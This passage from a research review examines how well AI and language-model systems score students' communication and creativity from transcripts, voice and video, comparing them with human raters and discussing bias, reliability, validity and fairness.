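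This overall figure overstates agreement for both the humans and the machine. It pools seven aspects of collaboration, and the humans and the machine all tended to score a group's emotional climate higher than its handling of conflict. Raters who only reproduced that difference would appear to agree even if they couldn't tell one group from another. Within single aspects, human agreement was below 0.637 for six of the seven. It was 0.112 for the context of the collaboration and −0.085 for how compatible the members' working styles were. Because the experts did not agree with each other on compatibility, a model cannot usefully match their ratings of it.

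The weakest result comes from the students most like the one in the opening example. SapienAI, the system in *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI*, scored 20 undergraduates' talks with four language models. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average weighted kappa of 0.41 with the human graders. The paper doesn't report how many graders there were or how well they agreed with each other, so the 0.41 could reflect poor software, inconsistent graders or both.

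For eight of the twelve rubric items, the model received only the transcript, so the average of 0.41 comes mostly from transcript scoring. On vocal expression, where the model also received voice measurements, kappa was 0.45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 0.11 for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. A school that switched to a newer model without repeating the comparison with human ratings could make its scores worse.

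### What the picture adds to words and voice

To test whether visual data improves automated scoring, researchers need to score the same people from words and voice, then add the visual data and check whether agreement with human ratings improves. Many studies instead compare a system that uses all three channels with systems that use only one. The three-channel system can easily outperform the best single-channel system by combining words and voice, even if the visual data contributes nothing.

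Suen and Hung (2026), in *An Interpretable Closed-Loop Intelligent Tutoring System for Multimodal Affective Feedback*, studied presentations by 120 instructors, not students, on Taiwanese online-course platforms. Three experts rated each video on seven scales. The reliability of their average rating ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, equivalent to about 0.54 to 0.73 for one expert. A model using words, voice, face and gaze had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 with the ratings, compared with about 0.34 to 0.56 when using only one of these channels.

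The researchers kept the test speakers out of training, which makes this result stronger than many. However, the test set was 15% of 120 instructors, or only 18 people, and cutting their videos into two-second clips does not increase that number. With 18 people, the correlation of 0.77 for the overall rating has an approximate 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.91.

Suen and Hung also estimated how much each channel influenced the model's scores. For the overall rating, facial features accounted for 35% of the total influence, voice for 34%, words for 20% and gaze for 11%. The picture clearly affected the scores, but these shares don't show how much accuracy the model would lose without it, since a facial feature can carry the same information as the voice. The word channel was also weak by current standards, because it was only a numerical summary of the speech.

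Studies that remove one channel at a time (words, voice or picture) come mainly from related tasks. *EMMR* (2026) tested a system that judges personality from video interviews. Removing the transcript made it substantially less accurate, and removing the picture or the voice also increased its errors, so the picture added something to words and voice. *AVI-Personality* (2026) compared many systems on the same kind of task and found that the best systems combining channels beat strong text-only ones by a relatively small margin. For some traits, a text-only system performed best.

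The gap was far larger in *SIGMA* (2026), where a system estimated the severity of depression from clinical interviews. On 56 test participants, the transcript alone reached 0.746 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Sound alone reached 0.002 and video alone 0.016, no better than giving everyone the average score. Even in the full system, swapping the sound or video between participants changed almost no predictions. A developer could truthfully describe such a system as analysing words, voice and face, even though voice and face barely affect its predictions.

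Delivery may reveal more about communication skills than about depression or personality. *Applying multimodal learning analytics to naturalistic recordings of clinical simulations* (2026) gives some support to this idea. In the study, 244 medical and social work students practised breaking bad news in teams. A model was 82% accurate in predicting human judgements of how comfortable the interaction was, and eye contact was its most influential predictor. Transcripts do not record eye contact, so video could plausibly matter here. But a predictor's influence within a model is, again, weaker evidence than a drop in accuracy when video is removed.

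In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) used software to extract timestamped evidence from the words, voice and picture in video interviews, then scored the interviews using that evidence. Their system ranked candidates more accurately than other multimodal systems. This shows that organising the evidence helps, but it doesn't show that including the picture helps, because the other systems used it too.

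How much video adds to automated scoring probably depends on the rubric item. It adds little for content and structure. In Suen and Hung's study, the models for topic and content gave facial features no weight, while gaze accounted for 80% of the influence in the model for eye contact. For an overall communication score, the evidence suggests that video adds a small gain at most once a capable language model has processed the words, but none of these studies measures that gain directly in learners' presentations.

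### Models that take the video directly

Geathers and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the videos themselves to score two items that can't be judged from a transcript: the pacing of the interview and the student's non-verbal encouragement of the patient. Krippendorff's alpha between the model and the experts was −0.47, which means they disagreed more than would be expected by chance.

Ten interviews give at most 20 scores on two items, so the exact value means little. The camera tended to show one person at a time, which made it hard to see how student and patient responded to each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable. The result is a reason to test newer models on non-verbal items, but it doesn't show how well they would do.

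*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested emotion recognition on 620 clips in which the words suggested a different emotion from the one people had assigned to the clip. Three models that accept both pictures and text identified 61% to 69% of the emotions correctly from the muted video alone, but only 13% to 22% when they were also given the transcript. Later models may have the same problem.

The models could evidently use the picture, but they stopped using it when the words conflicted with it. When the words matched the label, models given the words were right at least 90% of the time. An average over ordinary clips, where words and face usually agree, would therefore have hidden the problem. Some of the models tested were small, and larger ones may weigh words and face better.

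Something similar could happen when a model scores delivery. Suppose a student reads an excellent script in a monotone without looking up. A model that receives the video and the transcript may give a high mark for delivery because the text is good. Across a class, its delivery scores could still agree fairly well with the teacher's, since students who write well often prepare their delivery too. A school could check for this by having a student deliver the same script twice, once well and once badly, and seeing whether the delivery score changes.

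### The ceiling set by human raters

Random error in human ratings limits how closely any machine can match them. The error is unrelated to the machine's scores, but it spreads the human ratings out, and that lowers the correlation between the two. The attenuation formula describes the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human ratings × reliability of machine scores)

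The "true" correlation is what the correlation between machine and human scores would be if neither contained random error. For a perfect machine, the true correlation and the machine's reliability are both 1, so the ceiling on the observed correlation is the square root of the human reliability. In the ETS public speaking study, that ceiling was only 0.48 for word choice. For the overall score, it was 0.79 (√0.63) against one rater and 0.93 (√0.87) against the average of four.

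The formula can also show how much of a disappointing correlation is due to random error in the ratings. For the science talks, the reliability of the averaged human ratings was about 0.89, and the ratings from different models and prompts had an intraclass correlation of 0.93. The square root of 0.89 × 0.93 is 0.91, so the corrected correlation is 0.69/0.91, or 0.76. Random error therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.69 and a perfect correlation. The rest comes from differences in which qualities received high ratings from people and from models.

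Matching an expert as well as another expert does is a fairly easy test for a machine if the experts are inconsistent. If two equally reliable experts correlate at 0.50, a perfectly consistent machine that also correlates at 0.50 with one of them has a true correlation of 0.50/√0.50, or 0.71, with the experts' shared judgement. Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so the machine's scores account for only half the variation in that judgement. Google's kappas aren't correlations, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but a match at 0.45 should be interpreted with the same caution.

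Like the Spearman-Brown formula, the correction does not account for bias that raters share. Shared bias counts as part of the true score, so a machine that reproduces it appears more accurate.

### ETS's acceptance thresholds

In 2012 three ETS researchers, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer, published thresholds for automated scores in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They had mainly essays in mind, and they treated agreement as one part of a wider evaluation. Their main numerical tests are:

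- Quadratically weighted kappa and Pearson correlation between machine and human should both be at least 0.70. At 0.70, the two sets of scores share about half their variance.
- Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, with a stricter limit of 0.10 for subgroups of test-takers.

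Both of the first two tests are needed, because a machine could pass the second alone by matching raters who hardly agree with each other. The table shows the results of both tests as far as the published figures allow. The verdicts are approximate because the studies use different statistics, including rank correlations and averages over several raters.

| Study | Agreement among humans | Machine with humans | At least 0.70? | Within 0.10 of humans? |
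|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezayi and colleagues | Not given | F1 0.94 | Probably | Unknown |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0.63 to 0.83 with consensus | 0.76 | Overall, but for only one skill of three | Yes, overall |
| Suen and Hung | 0.78 to 0.89 (average of three) | 0.69 to 0.78 | Six scales of seven | Unclear |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.70 | Overall, but for only three aspects of seven | Yes, overall |
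| Schmälzle and colleagues | 0.86 and 0.92 | 0.69 | Narrowly misses | Unclear |
| Globerson and colleagues | 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar | Apparently not | Yes |
| *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI* | Not given | 0.41 | No | Unknown |

Learners would often see a separate score for each skill, so the results for single skills matter more than the overall results. On that basis, a school could defend using the model tested by Hasan and colleagues to score how well students empower patients, but it would struggle to defend using the model to score how explicit students are.

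Researchers leave out the test of average scores more often than any other, and *CLARA* shows why it matters. On communication, the model ranked the discussions much as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but its average score was 78.3 out of 100 and theirs was 72.3. Dividing this six-point gap by the typical standard deviation of the two sets of scores gives 0.86, almost six times the ETS limit of 0.15. The result exceeds the limit on all seven aspects of collaboration, and the smallest is 0.24. Ten discussions are too few to measure these gaps precisely, but they give no evidence that a school could use the model's raw scores in place of the experts'.

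The model scored some aspects higher than the experts did and others lower, so no single adjustment would correct its scores. Its scores also varied less than the experts' on most aspects. A teacher looking for the groups with the most serious problems could miss them because their scores would be closer to the middle.

Hasan and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in harshness before comparing them. This is reasonable for testing whether a model recognises better conversations, but the differences it removes could push a student below a pass mark.

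### What a match with human raters establishes

Close agreement shows that software can predict how particular raters would score particular people on a particular task. Such a prediction can be useful to a student who is practicing and can't get a teacher's opinion in time. Other kinds of evidence are needed to show whether the raters were measuring the skill and whether their scores predict outcomes such as job performance.

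The agreement also applies only to scoring from transcripts. A system that adds facial scoring can make errors that a transcript-based judge can't, such as mistaking a shadow for a frown or partial facial paralysis for boredom. The transcript results don't show how often these errors occur.

A system can agree well with human ratings overall even if its facial score is faulty. Suppose a system's word score correlates at 0.76 with human ratings, and a developer adds a facial score that is pure noise. If words get 80% of the weight and the face 20%, with both on the same scale, the combined correlation is 0.8 × 0.76 / √(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.74. The system still passes the ETS threshold, so the developer may conclude that the facial score is harmless.

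For a student whose facial score is two standard deviations below average, though, the facial part alone lowers the final score by about half a standard deviation (0.2 × 2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²)). If the software consistently misreads faces like theirs, this will happen every time they record a talk. A study of 24 speeches or 18 test speakers would be too small to detect the 0.02 drop in the correlation.

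Developers can use the shuffling test in *SIGMA* to check whether facial measurements affect a system's scores. They keep each student's words and voice, swap in another student's facial measurements, and score everyone again. If the scores hardly change, the school has no reason to film anyone's face for scoring. If they do change, the developer needs to show that the students' own facial measurements brought the scores closer to human ratings of delivery, in speakers whose data wasn't used to build the system.

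## Scoring creativity

A school has some reason to film a talk when scoring communication, because delivery is part of communication. It is less clear what video adds to a creativity score, since an idea is no less original when the speaker mumbles and looks down.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually call an idea or product creative if it is both original and useful, or at least suited to the task. For example, in *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues (2025) told people rating short stories that an original story is one most people would not think of, and an appropriate one is valuable and reasonable in its context.

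A creative idea is both original and useful. Suppose a prompt asks students how to cut food waste in the school canteen. Smaller plates might work, but half the class will suggest them. Training pigeons to clear the trays is original but impractical. A notice at the till showing which dish people wasted most the day before is arguably both original and useful.

Judgements of creativity have no answer key, so the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982, uses a panel of experts. Everyone does the same task, and the experts rate each product without conferring. They compare the products with one another and rely on their own sense of what is creative instead of a detailed rubric. If the ratings agree well enough, researchers average them. Because the technique relies on experts to recognise creativity, it cannot correct a prejudice they all share.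 According to *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories*, automated scoring has a different weakness because it makes a single model the "absolute norm" instead of relying on a consensus.

Researchers can also train raters to apply written criteria. In Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, two trained students scored ideas from 1 to 5 by how uncommon, remote from usual thinking and clever they were. The intraclass correlation for their scores was 0.93, far above most of the figures for public speaking.

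Children's answers can be harder to score. University of Georgia's *AI could improve assessments of childhood creativity* describes a third grader who was asked for a surprising use for a hat and wrote "you cut off the shade part and it will look silly". Judges' scores for this answer ranged from 1 to 4. Some objected that it was still a hat, while others thought the answer was funny and inventive for a child of that age.

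### Product, process and person

A creativity score of 3 out of 6 could describe what a student made, how the student made it, or how creative the student seems as a person. In *CreBench* (2025), a collection of design problems solved by students and AI, experts rate the idea, the process and the finished drawing separately. A student can explore many good alternatives and still end up with a dull design, or find a clever one at the first attempt.

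Voice and face clearly matter to the product when it is a performance. A comic monologue, for example, depends on timing, which a transcript loses. But voice and face have little to do with the quality of a canteen proposal. They might show something about the process, such as a student hesitating between two options, but most of the thinking happens before a prepared talk, and a thoughtful expression doesn't show that the thought was any good. A camera best captures the impression of being a creative person, from an animated manner or unusual clothes. Scoring that impression is harder to justify than scoring the product or the process, because observers could agree about who looks creative and be wrong about who has the ideas.

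None of the studies described here tests whether adding face or voice brings a score closer to experts' ratings of a learner's ideas. *Uncovering interactive effects of affective voice tone and personality diversity* examines tone of voice and creativity in pairs of people, but it measures creativity from words alone, by asking for nouns and calculating how unrelated they are. The study therefore treats tone as something that may accompany creativity, and it gives no grounds for awarding marks for tone.

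Researchers have scored how creative a video is as a film. For *6 Seconds of Sound and Vision*, Redi, O'Hare and colleagues (2014) had online workers label more than 3,800 very short videos as creative or not. Their software classified the videos best when it used measures of both novelty and aesthetic value. A video could do well on these measures with nobody in it, so the result is weak evidence about whether software can score the creativity of students talking to a webcam.

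### Rare answers and distant words

Much of the work on automatic scoring uses the Alternate Uses Task, in which people have a few minutes to list original uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick or a fork. One way to score an answer is to subtract from 1 the proportion of people who gave it. If 40 of 100 students say that a brick can hold a door open and only one suggests grinding it up for pigment, the doorstop answer scores 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and the pigment answer scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

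Someone must decide which answers are the same before counting them. *MuseScorer* (2025) uses a language model to sort ideas into groups, and warns that cultural and educational differences in language may affect the sorting. A nonsensical answer will also score 0.99 if nobody else gives it, and the pigment idea would lose its advantage in a class that had just visited a pottery. The "originality" measure in the system by Guerrero-Sosa and colleagues counts rare words, which is even cruder because jargon alone can raise the score.

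Semantic distance measures how unrelated an answer is to the object. Software represents each word or phrase as a vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, so that words with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. For vectors a and b at an angle θ, the distance is:

semantic distance = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction, a · b, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. "Fork" is (4, 3), which has a length of 5.

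| Answer | Vector | a · b | Cosine | Distance from "fork" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat pasta | (3, 4) | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Rake a doll's garden | (0, 5) | 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Parliament | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0/25 = 0 | 1.00 |

The doll's garden scores higher than pasta, as it should, but "parliament" scores higher than both. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer would work. Domanti and colleagues quote a real case in which "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" are 68 degrees apart, a distance of 0.63. They also cite research in which semantic distance correlated with human ratings at only 0.20.

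### Models trained on ratings, and language-model judges

Training a model on human ratings gives much better agreement. OCSAI, a free scoring tool, uses a version of the language model GPT-3 trained further on 27,217 rated answers to the Alternate Uses Task. Domanti and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.81 between its scores and those of human raters. A similar model, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. *Automated assessment of creativity in multilingual narratives* also reports a correlation of 0.81, for the originality of short stories in English.

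Agreement between automated and human scores tends to drop when the answers come from a new dataset. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* tested OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4 on about 50,000 answers from eight German datasets and found correlations of 0.46 to 0.66. It notes that earlier correlations of 0.80 and above came only from tests on held-out answers from the English dataset used for training. A school that uses its own prompts should expect correlations closer to the German ones until it has checked.

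These models also learn features that correlate with high ratings. Geniblazo and Laverghetta (2026), in *An Explainable AI Analysis of Automated Creativity Scoring Models*, estimated how much each piece of an answer raised or lowered its score. In all four models they examined, correctly spelled words added more to the score than misspelled ones. Automated scoring of drawings has a similar problem. In *Pencils to Pixels* (2025), experts rewarded originality, ease of interpretation and good use of the starting shape, while the automatic score depended largely on the amount of ink, so a child could raise it by shading in the background.

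Language models' originality ratings match human ones more closely when the prompt includes rated examples. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) found that two models' ratings correlated with human ones at 0.60 and 0.67 without examples, and at 0.74 and 0.76 with them. Without examples, the models' scores followed how remote and uncommon an answer was much more than how clever it was, which could favour far-fetched answers over clever ones.

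Judges may also fail to separate originality from appropriateness, the two halves of the definition. When op 't Hof and colleagues had Chinese and Dutch students rate 16 stories, the students' average scores for the two qualities were almost unrelated or negatively related. The scores from two AI systems, ChatGPT 3.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, rose and fell together. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so a school would need to repeat this comparison with the model it plans to use.

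*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes language-model judges as prone to scoring generously and giving longer answers higher scores. Three common ways of making a model reason before scoring strengthened the link between length and score. The paper's own method, which separates analysing an answer from judging it, weakened that link by about 6%.

### How much the wording is worth

Domanti and colleagues tested how wording affects scores by shortening answers. They audio-recorded 81 Italian psychology students giving uses for a shoe and a fork, and ran 81 ChatGPT sessions on the same tasks. An experimenter transcribed the students' answers by hand, and nobody scored their voices. Three automatic systems rated all 4,813 answers, first in full and then with only the core idea left. For example, one answer from an earlier study gives its core idea as "Portable Zen Garden", then describes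 sand, pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks.

Domanti and colleagues report separate averages for the more original and less original halves of the students. The table shows the midpoint of those two averages.

| Rater | What it rated | ChatGPT's answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.41 |
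| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.66 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.03 |

People rated the students' and ChatGPT's answers about equally. GPT-4o scored ChatGPT's full answers much higher than the students', but scored them lower once the detail was removed. Domanti and colleagues conclude that, without the detail, none of the three systems still favored AI answers. They base this on a comparison with the more original half of the students. That comparison favored the students, because they picked this half separately for each system using that system's own scores. OCSAI still scored ChatGPT above the midpoint of the two halves.

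Cutting an answer can also remove part of the idea. The toothpick rake, for example, is arguably the best part of the Zen garden. No one asked people to rate the shortened answers, so human ratings might have fallen too.

Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, partly avoided this problem by rewording AI answers more concisely while keeping the core ideas. On four automatic measures, the typical gap between AI and human originality fell from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80, so wording explained slightly less than half of the AI's advantage. The rest could reflect better ideas or a scoring preference that rewording didn't remove.

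Whether credit for detail is a mistake depends on how the school defines creativity. Researchers who use the Alternate Uses Task normally score elaboration separately from originality. Google's rubric for Vantage, its system of group tasks with AI teammates, includes "elaborating" as part of creativity, along with the number, originality and quality of ideas. Under that rubric, a more detailed answer can deserve a higher score, provided the additions develop the idea.

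### The OpenMic trial

The test closest to a school assignment is in the report by Globerson and colleagues that also covers Google's collaboration test. OpenMic, a start-up that develops AI tools for assessing soft skills, gave 280 high school students a short story and asked them to design a news segment based on it. The assignment included several smaller tasks, such as writing questions for an interview with a character. OpenMic's experts wrote a rubric for scoring each item from 0 to 2, and trained experts and a Gemini model applied it.

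The researchers used 100 submissions to improve the prompt and the rubric, then tested the model on the other 180. Kappa between the model and the experts was 0.66 on single items, and their total scores correlated at 0.88. With 180 students, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.84 to 0.91, so sampling error is not a serious concern.

The model and the expert agree more closely on the total than on single items, partly because errors on different items cancel out. Suppose a submission has ten items, each with a variance of 1, that model and expert correlate at 0.66 on any one item, and that scores on different items correlate at 0.20. Each total then has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.20 = 28. The covariance between the totals is 10 × 0.66 + 90 × 0.20 = 24.6, and their correlation is 24.6/28, or 0.88. The number of items and the 0.20 are invented, and kappa is not quite a correlation,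 but the example shows that a modest match on each item can produce a very close match on the total. A school that reports only totals is therefore using scores that match the expert's more closely than the item scores a student sees in feedback.

Globerson and colleagues call the tasks "multimedia" but do not say whether the model received video, sound or only text. Elidan and Haramaty (2026), in *Towards developing future-ready skills with generative AI*, give character interviews and media articles as examples of the work. Neither account mentions scoring gaze, facial expression, gesture or tone, so the 0.88 figure is not evidence that creativity can be scored from those cues.

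Neither account reports how closely two human experts agreed, so readers cannot tell whether 0.66 is near the limit. The experts were OpenMic's own. The trial also covered English language arts, and a student who reads carefully and writes well would probably score points on many items, whether a person or the model marked them. Marking writing separately would show how much of the total score reflected creativity. Google has so far published results for Vantage's own creativity tasks only from conversations in which a language model played the student.

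### Language, culture and help from AI

In the Georgia study, human judges who knew nothing about the children disagreed more about answers from some groups, including Latino students who were learning English. Denis Dumas, who worked on the study, said that bilingual children formulate their responses differently. Greater disagreement doesn't mean lower marks, but a model trained on these ratings has less consistent examples to learn from for bilingual children and may score them less accurately.

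The spelling effect could directly lower second-language writers' marks. Spoken answers would avoid this because the speech recogniser does the spelling, but a word it transcribes incorrectly could change the idea.

Two studies suggest further problems, though neither scored creativity. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), language-model judges scored the same content higher in Hindi and Hebrew than in Italian, French or Spanish. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a model gave higher scores to English essays by speakers of European languages than to those by speakers of East Asian languages in the same proficiency band. The bands are wide, so the speakers of European languages may have written somewhat better essays within each one.

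Culture affects human judgements of creativity as well. In the story experiment by op ‘t Hof and colleagues, Chinese and Western raters, both human and AI, found stories from their own culture more appropriate. Both groups rated the same 16 stories, so differences in story quality can't explain this, but translation might, because each group read the other's stories in translation. Both groups also rated the Chinese stories more original, but there were only eight stories from each culture, and the eight Chinese stories may have been more original.

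The largest study concerns the PISA test of 15-year-olds, which added creative thinking in 2022. Cen, Bokhove and McIntyre analysed data from 137,851 students in 63 countries and economies, grouped into ten cultural clusters, in *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment*. On 25 of 30 items, students with the same overall level of creative thinking did better in one cluster than in another. These differences didn't follow a simple East-West divide. Possible causes include unfamiliar scenarios and the requirement to give two or three different ideas, which may suit students used to voicing every idea more than those taught to look for one good one.

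Cen and colleagues treat these results as a reason to examine the items, not as proof of unfairness. Any unfairness in the items would arise before software is involved, and a model that reproduced the PISA scores perfectly would reproduce it too. OECD's *Creative minds in action* describes a later project in which 15 research teams rescored answers from students in their own countries. Local judges should understand local references better, but a high score from one team may not mean the same as a high score from another.

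None of this shows how much an automatic creativity score misjudges students from one language group when experts rate their ideas as highly as everyone else's. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of the field, reports that current tools are promising for analysing groups in particular languages but that cultural fairness remains a significant challenge. A school could start to measure the problem by scoring a set of answers twice, once as written and once with only the grammar and spelling corrected.

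Help from AI can also widen the gap between classmates. BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows* reports that Min Tang and colleagues gave creative tasks to 202 university students in Germany, some working with another person and some with ChatGPT. Domanti and colleagues write that the automated scorer OCSAI, unlike human raters, overestimated the originality of the answers produced with ChatGPT, and that adjusting for length shrank this advantage considerably. A student who has a chatbot expand a brief idea into a paragraph may therefore score higher than a classmate who states a better idea in a few words.

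## Validity tests that go beyond agreement

Scoring software can agree closely with human raters across a whole class and still have faults, such as raising a student's creativity score when a chatbot pads out the student's idea. The table lists tests that can find such faults and shows whether any study described here has run them on automated scores from recorded school or university tasks.

| Question | How to test it | On recorded school or university tasks? |
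|---|---|---|
| Does the score repeat when the skill has not changed? | Record the same people again on another day or task | Yes, but for personality in mock interviews |
| Does it follow other measures of the same skill? | Compare it with something other than ratings of the same recording | Only with personality questionnaires |
| Does it stay apart from measures of different skills? | Compare the scores for different skills with each other | Yes, but again for personality |
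| Does it predict later performance? | Follow people up | No |
| Does it ignore irrelevant changes? | Alter one thing and score the recording again | Only changes of wording, in transcripts |
| Does it hold up when people try to raise it? | Coach people on what the software measures | No |

### Two studies of automated job interviews

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) scored the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They built models on three sets of mock interviews, one with 324 online workers and two with American undergraduates (432 and 317). They applied the models to another 99 undergraduates, who did the interview twice. The software used the transcript, the sound of the voice, head position and facial movements.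 The researchers left out emotion labels because Barrett and colleagues had raised doubts about them.

For each trait, Hickman and colleagues trained some models to predict people's own questionnaire answers and others to predict ratings by students who had watched the videos. The two kinds of model gave very different results.

Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, scored 15 work competencies, such as adaptability, problem solving and communication. They trained their models on recordings of real applicants for mostly entry-level jobs in the United States. Thirty trained evaluators watched the videos and rated the answers, but the software received only the words, so the results don't apply to scoring faces or voices. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells automated interview scoring. Other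 researchers can request the processed data, but HireVue does not share the videos, the transcripts or the full list of questions.

### Whether the score repeats

The 99 undergraduates answered the same six questions twice, about two weeks apart on average. Scores from the models trained on viewers' ratings had an average retest correlation of 0.50, ranging from 0.23 for emotional stability to 0.70 for extraversion. Liff and colleagues found an average of 0.72 across the 12 competencies for which they had enough data, using about 180,000 pairs of responses roughly six weeks apart. Communication had the highest correlation, 0.82, partly because the software averaged its score over about five answers.

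Even with these correlations, a person's score can change considerably between tests. If r is the retest correlation, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation √(2(1 − r)) times that of the scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About 32% of people would get a second score at least a point away from their first with a retest correlation of 0.50, and about 18% would with a correlation of 0.72.

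Some of that change in scores may be real. The undergraduates could have improved with practice or had a worse day, and neither study can separate real change from software error. But both figures may overstate how consistent the scores would be on a new topic. The undergraduates answered the same questions twice, and some of the applicants were reapplying for the same job, so many people probably retold the same story.

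The choice of features also affects how steady the scores are. An earlier version of the personality models counted only categories of words, such as words about anxiety, and gave steadier scores than the final version, which also counted particular words and two-word phrases. Hickman and colleagues think this is because people use different words when they tell a different story, even when the words belong to the same categories.

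A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. One model trained on students' own questionnaire answers gave agreeableness scores with a retest correlation of 0.85. But across the two occasions, its scores correlated at only 0.06 and 0.21 with those of two other models built to measure the same trait. Its scores evidently reflected something stable about the students, perhaps in their voices or vocabulary, but there is little reason to think it was agreeableness.

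Schools also need the score to rise when a student improves, but neither study included any teaching between the recordings. A developer could test this by teaching half a class to structure a talk, recording everyone before and after, and checking whether the taught half's scores rise more.

### Other measures of the same skill

Liff and colleagues report a "convergent validity" of 0.66, but this is the correlation between the software's scores and human ratings of the same answers, which the previous sections called agreement. For the personality models trained on viewers' ratings, the equivalent correlation was about 0.40 on the original interview questions and only slightly lower, at 0.37, for people who had answered different ones. This result is useful because some companies let clients write their own questions.

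A stronger test would compare the score with evidence from outside the recording. For communication, that could be how well a live audience understood another talk by the student, or how classmates rated the student after a term of group work. The closest either study comes is a personality questionnaire. Models trained to predict people's answers to it reached only 0.07 on a new group, which is practically nothing.

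That result may not be entirely due to the software. The human viewers' ratings also matched people's descriptions of themselves poorly, with average correlations from 0.09 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for extraversion. A few minutes of video may contain little information about whether someone finishes their work on time, or people may describe themselves inaccurately.

### Whether different skills get different scores

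Many systems show learners several scores, which makes sense only if the scores measure different things. In the personality study, scores from the models trained on viewers' ratings correlated at 0.37 with human ratings of the same trait and at about 0.20 with ratings of the other four, which shows some separation, but not much. The models built on the group of 317 undergraduates did worse. Their scores for different traits correlated with each other at about 0.39, slightly higher than their 0.36 correlation with human ratings of the intended trait.

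The competency scores overlapped more. On average, two different competencies correlated at 0.58, and communication correlated with the others at 0.74. The communication score therefore correlated more strongly with the software's other scores than with human ratings of communication.

Liff and colleagues partly attribute this overlap to their procedure, in which raters scored communication alongside another competency for every answer. The software probably added to it, because all 15 competency scores drew on numerical representations of students' words from a language model that the developers had first trained to predict communication ratings. A student's "problem solving" score could therefore reflect how fluently they explained their solution as much as the solution itself.

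The overlap weakens any feedback that compares one skill with another. Suppose a student sees "adaptability 4, teamwork 3" and decides to work on teamwork. If the two scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

With the study's averages, this is (0.72 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.33. For communication against another competency, it is (0.77 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.12. Both figures are rough and would be somewhat higher if a bad day lowered both scores together, because subtracting one score from the other would cancel the shared drop. Even so, a student who practises whichever skill scored lowest will often be responding to a difference that arose by chance.

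### Predicting later performance

Liff and colleagues compared interview scores with job performance for 1,124 people in five organisations. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24. In one organisation, the researchers compared the interview scores of 259 call-centre agents with customers' answers to a satisfaction survey. In another, supervisors rated new maintenance workers on a three-point scale after three months in the job.

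A correlation of 0.24 is modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people in the top half for interview score will also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% by chance. Human interviewers do not do much better. Liff and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people, which corresponds to about 60%. Nobody scored these interviews by hand, so this compares different applicants and jobs.

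The true relationship could be stronger than 0.24, because employers have performance records only for people they hired. If they mostly hired applicants with high scores, the scores of those hired would differ little and would predict performance less well. An admissions office would have the same problem if it compared its scores with the later grades of admitted students.

This is the best evidence here that an automated score predicts something people care about, but very little of it applies to schools. The participants were adults answering structured questions, mostly about their own experience, and the outcomes were customer and supervisor satisfaction. A 14-year-old presenting a science project is doing a different task, which depends heavily on knowing the science.

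Hickman and colleagues' study is more relevant to schools because it includes undergraduates' grades and admissions test scores. They report that the automated scores predicted academic outcomes, with correlations of up to 0.22 for high school grades and −0.25 for a maths test, on which students scored as more agreeable did worse. However, the students had finished high school and taken the test before they recorded their videos. None of the trait scores correlated significantly with college grades in either group of undergraduates, and the highest correlation was 0.11. The students also reported their own grades and test scores, though people usually do so fairly accurately.

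The published correlations exclude interviews that were unusable because of technical problems such as missing sound. These made up 35 of 467 completed interviews in one group of undergraduates and 44 of 361 in the other. In a class, those students would still need a mark.

### Changing the picture and keeping the person

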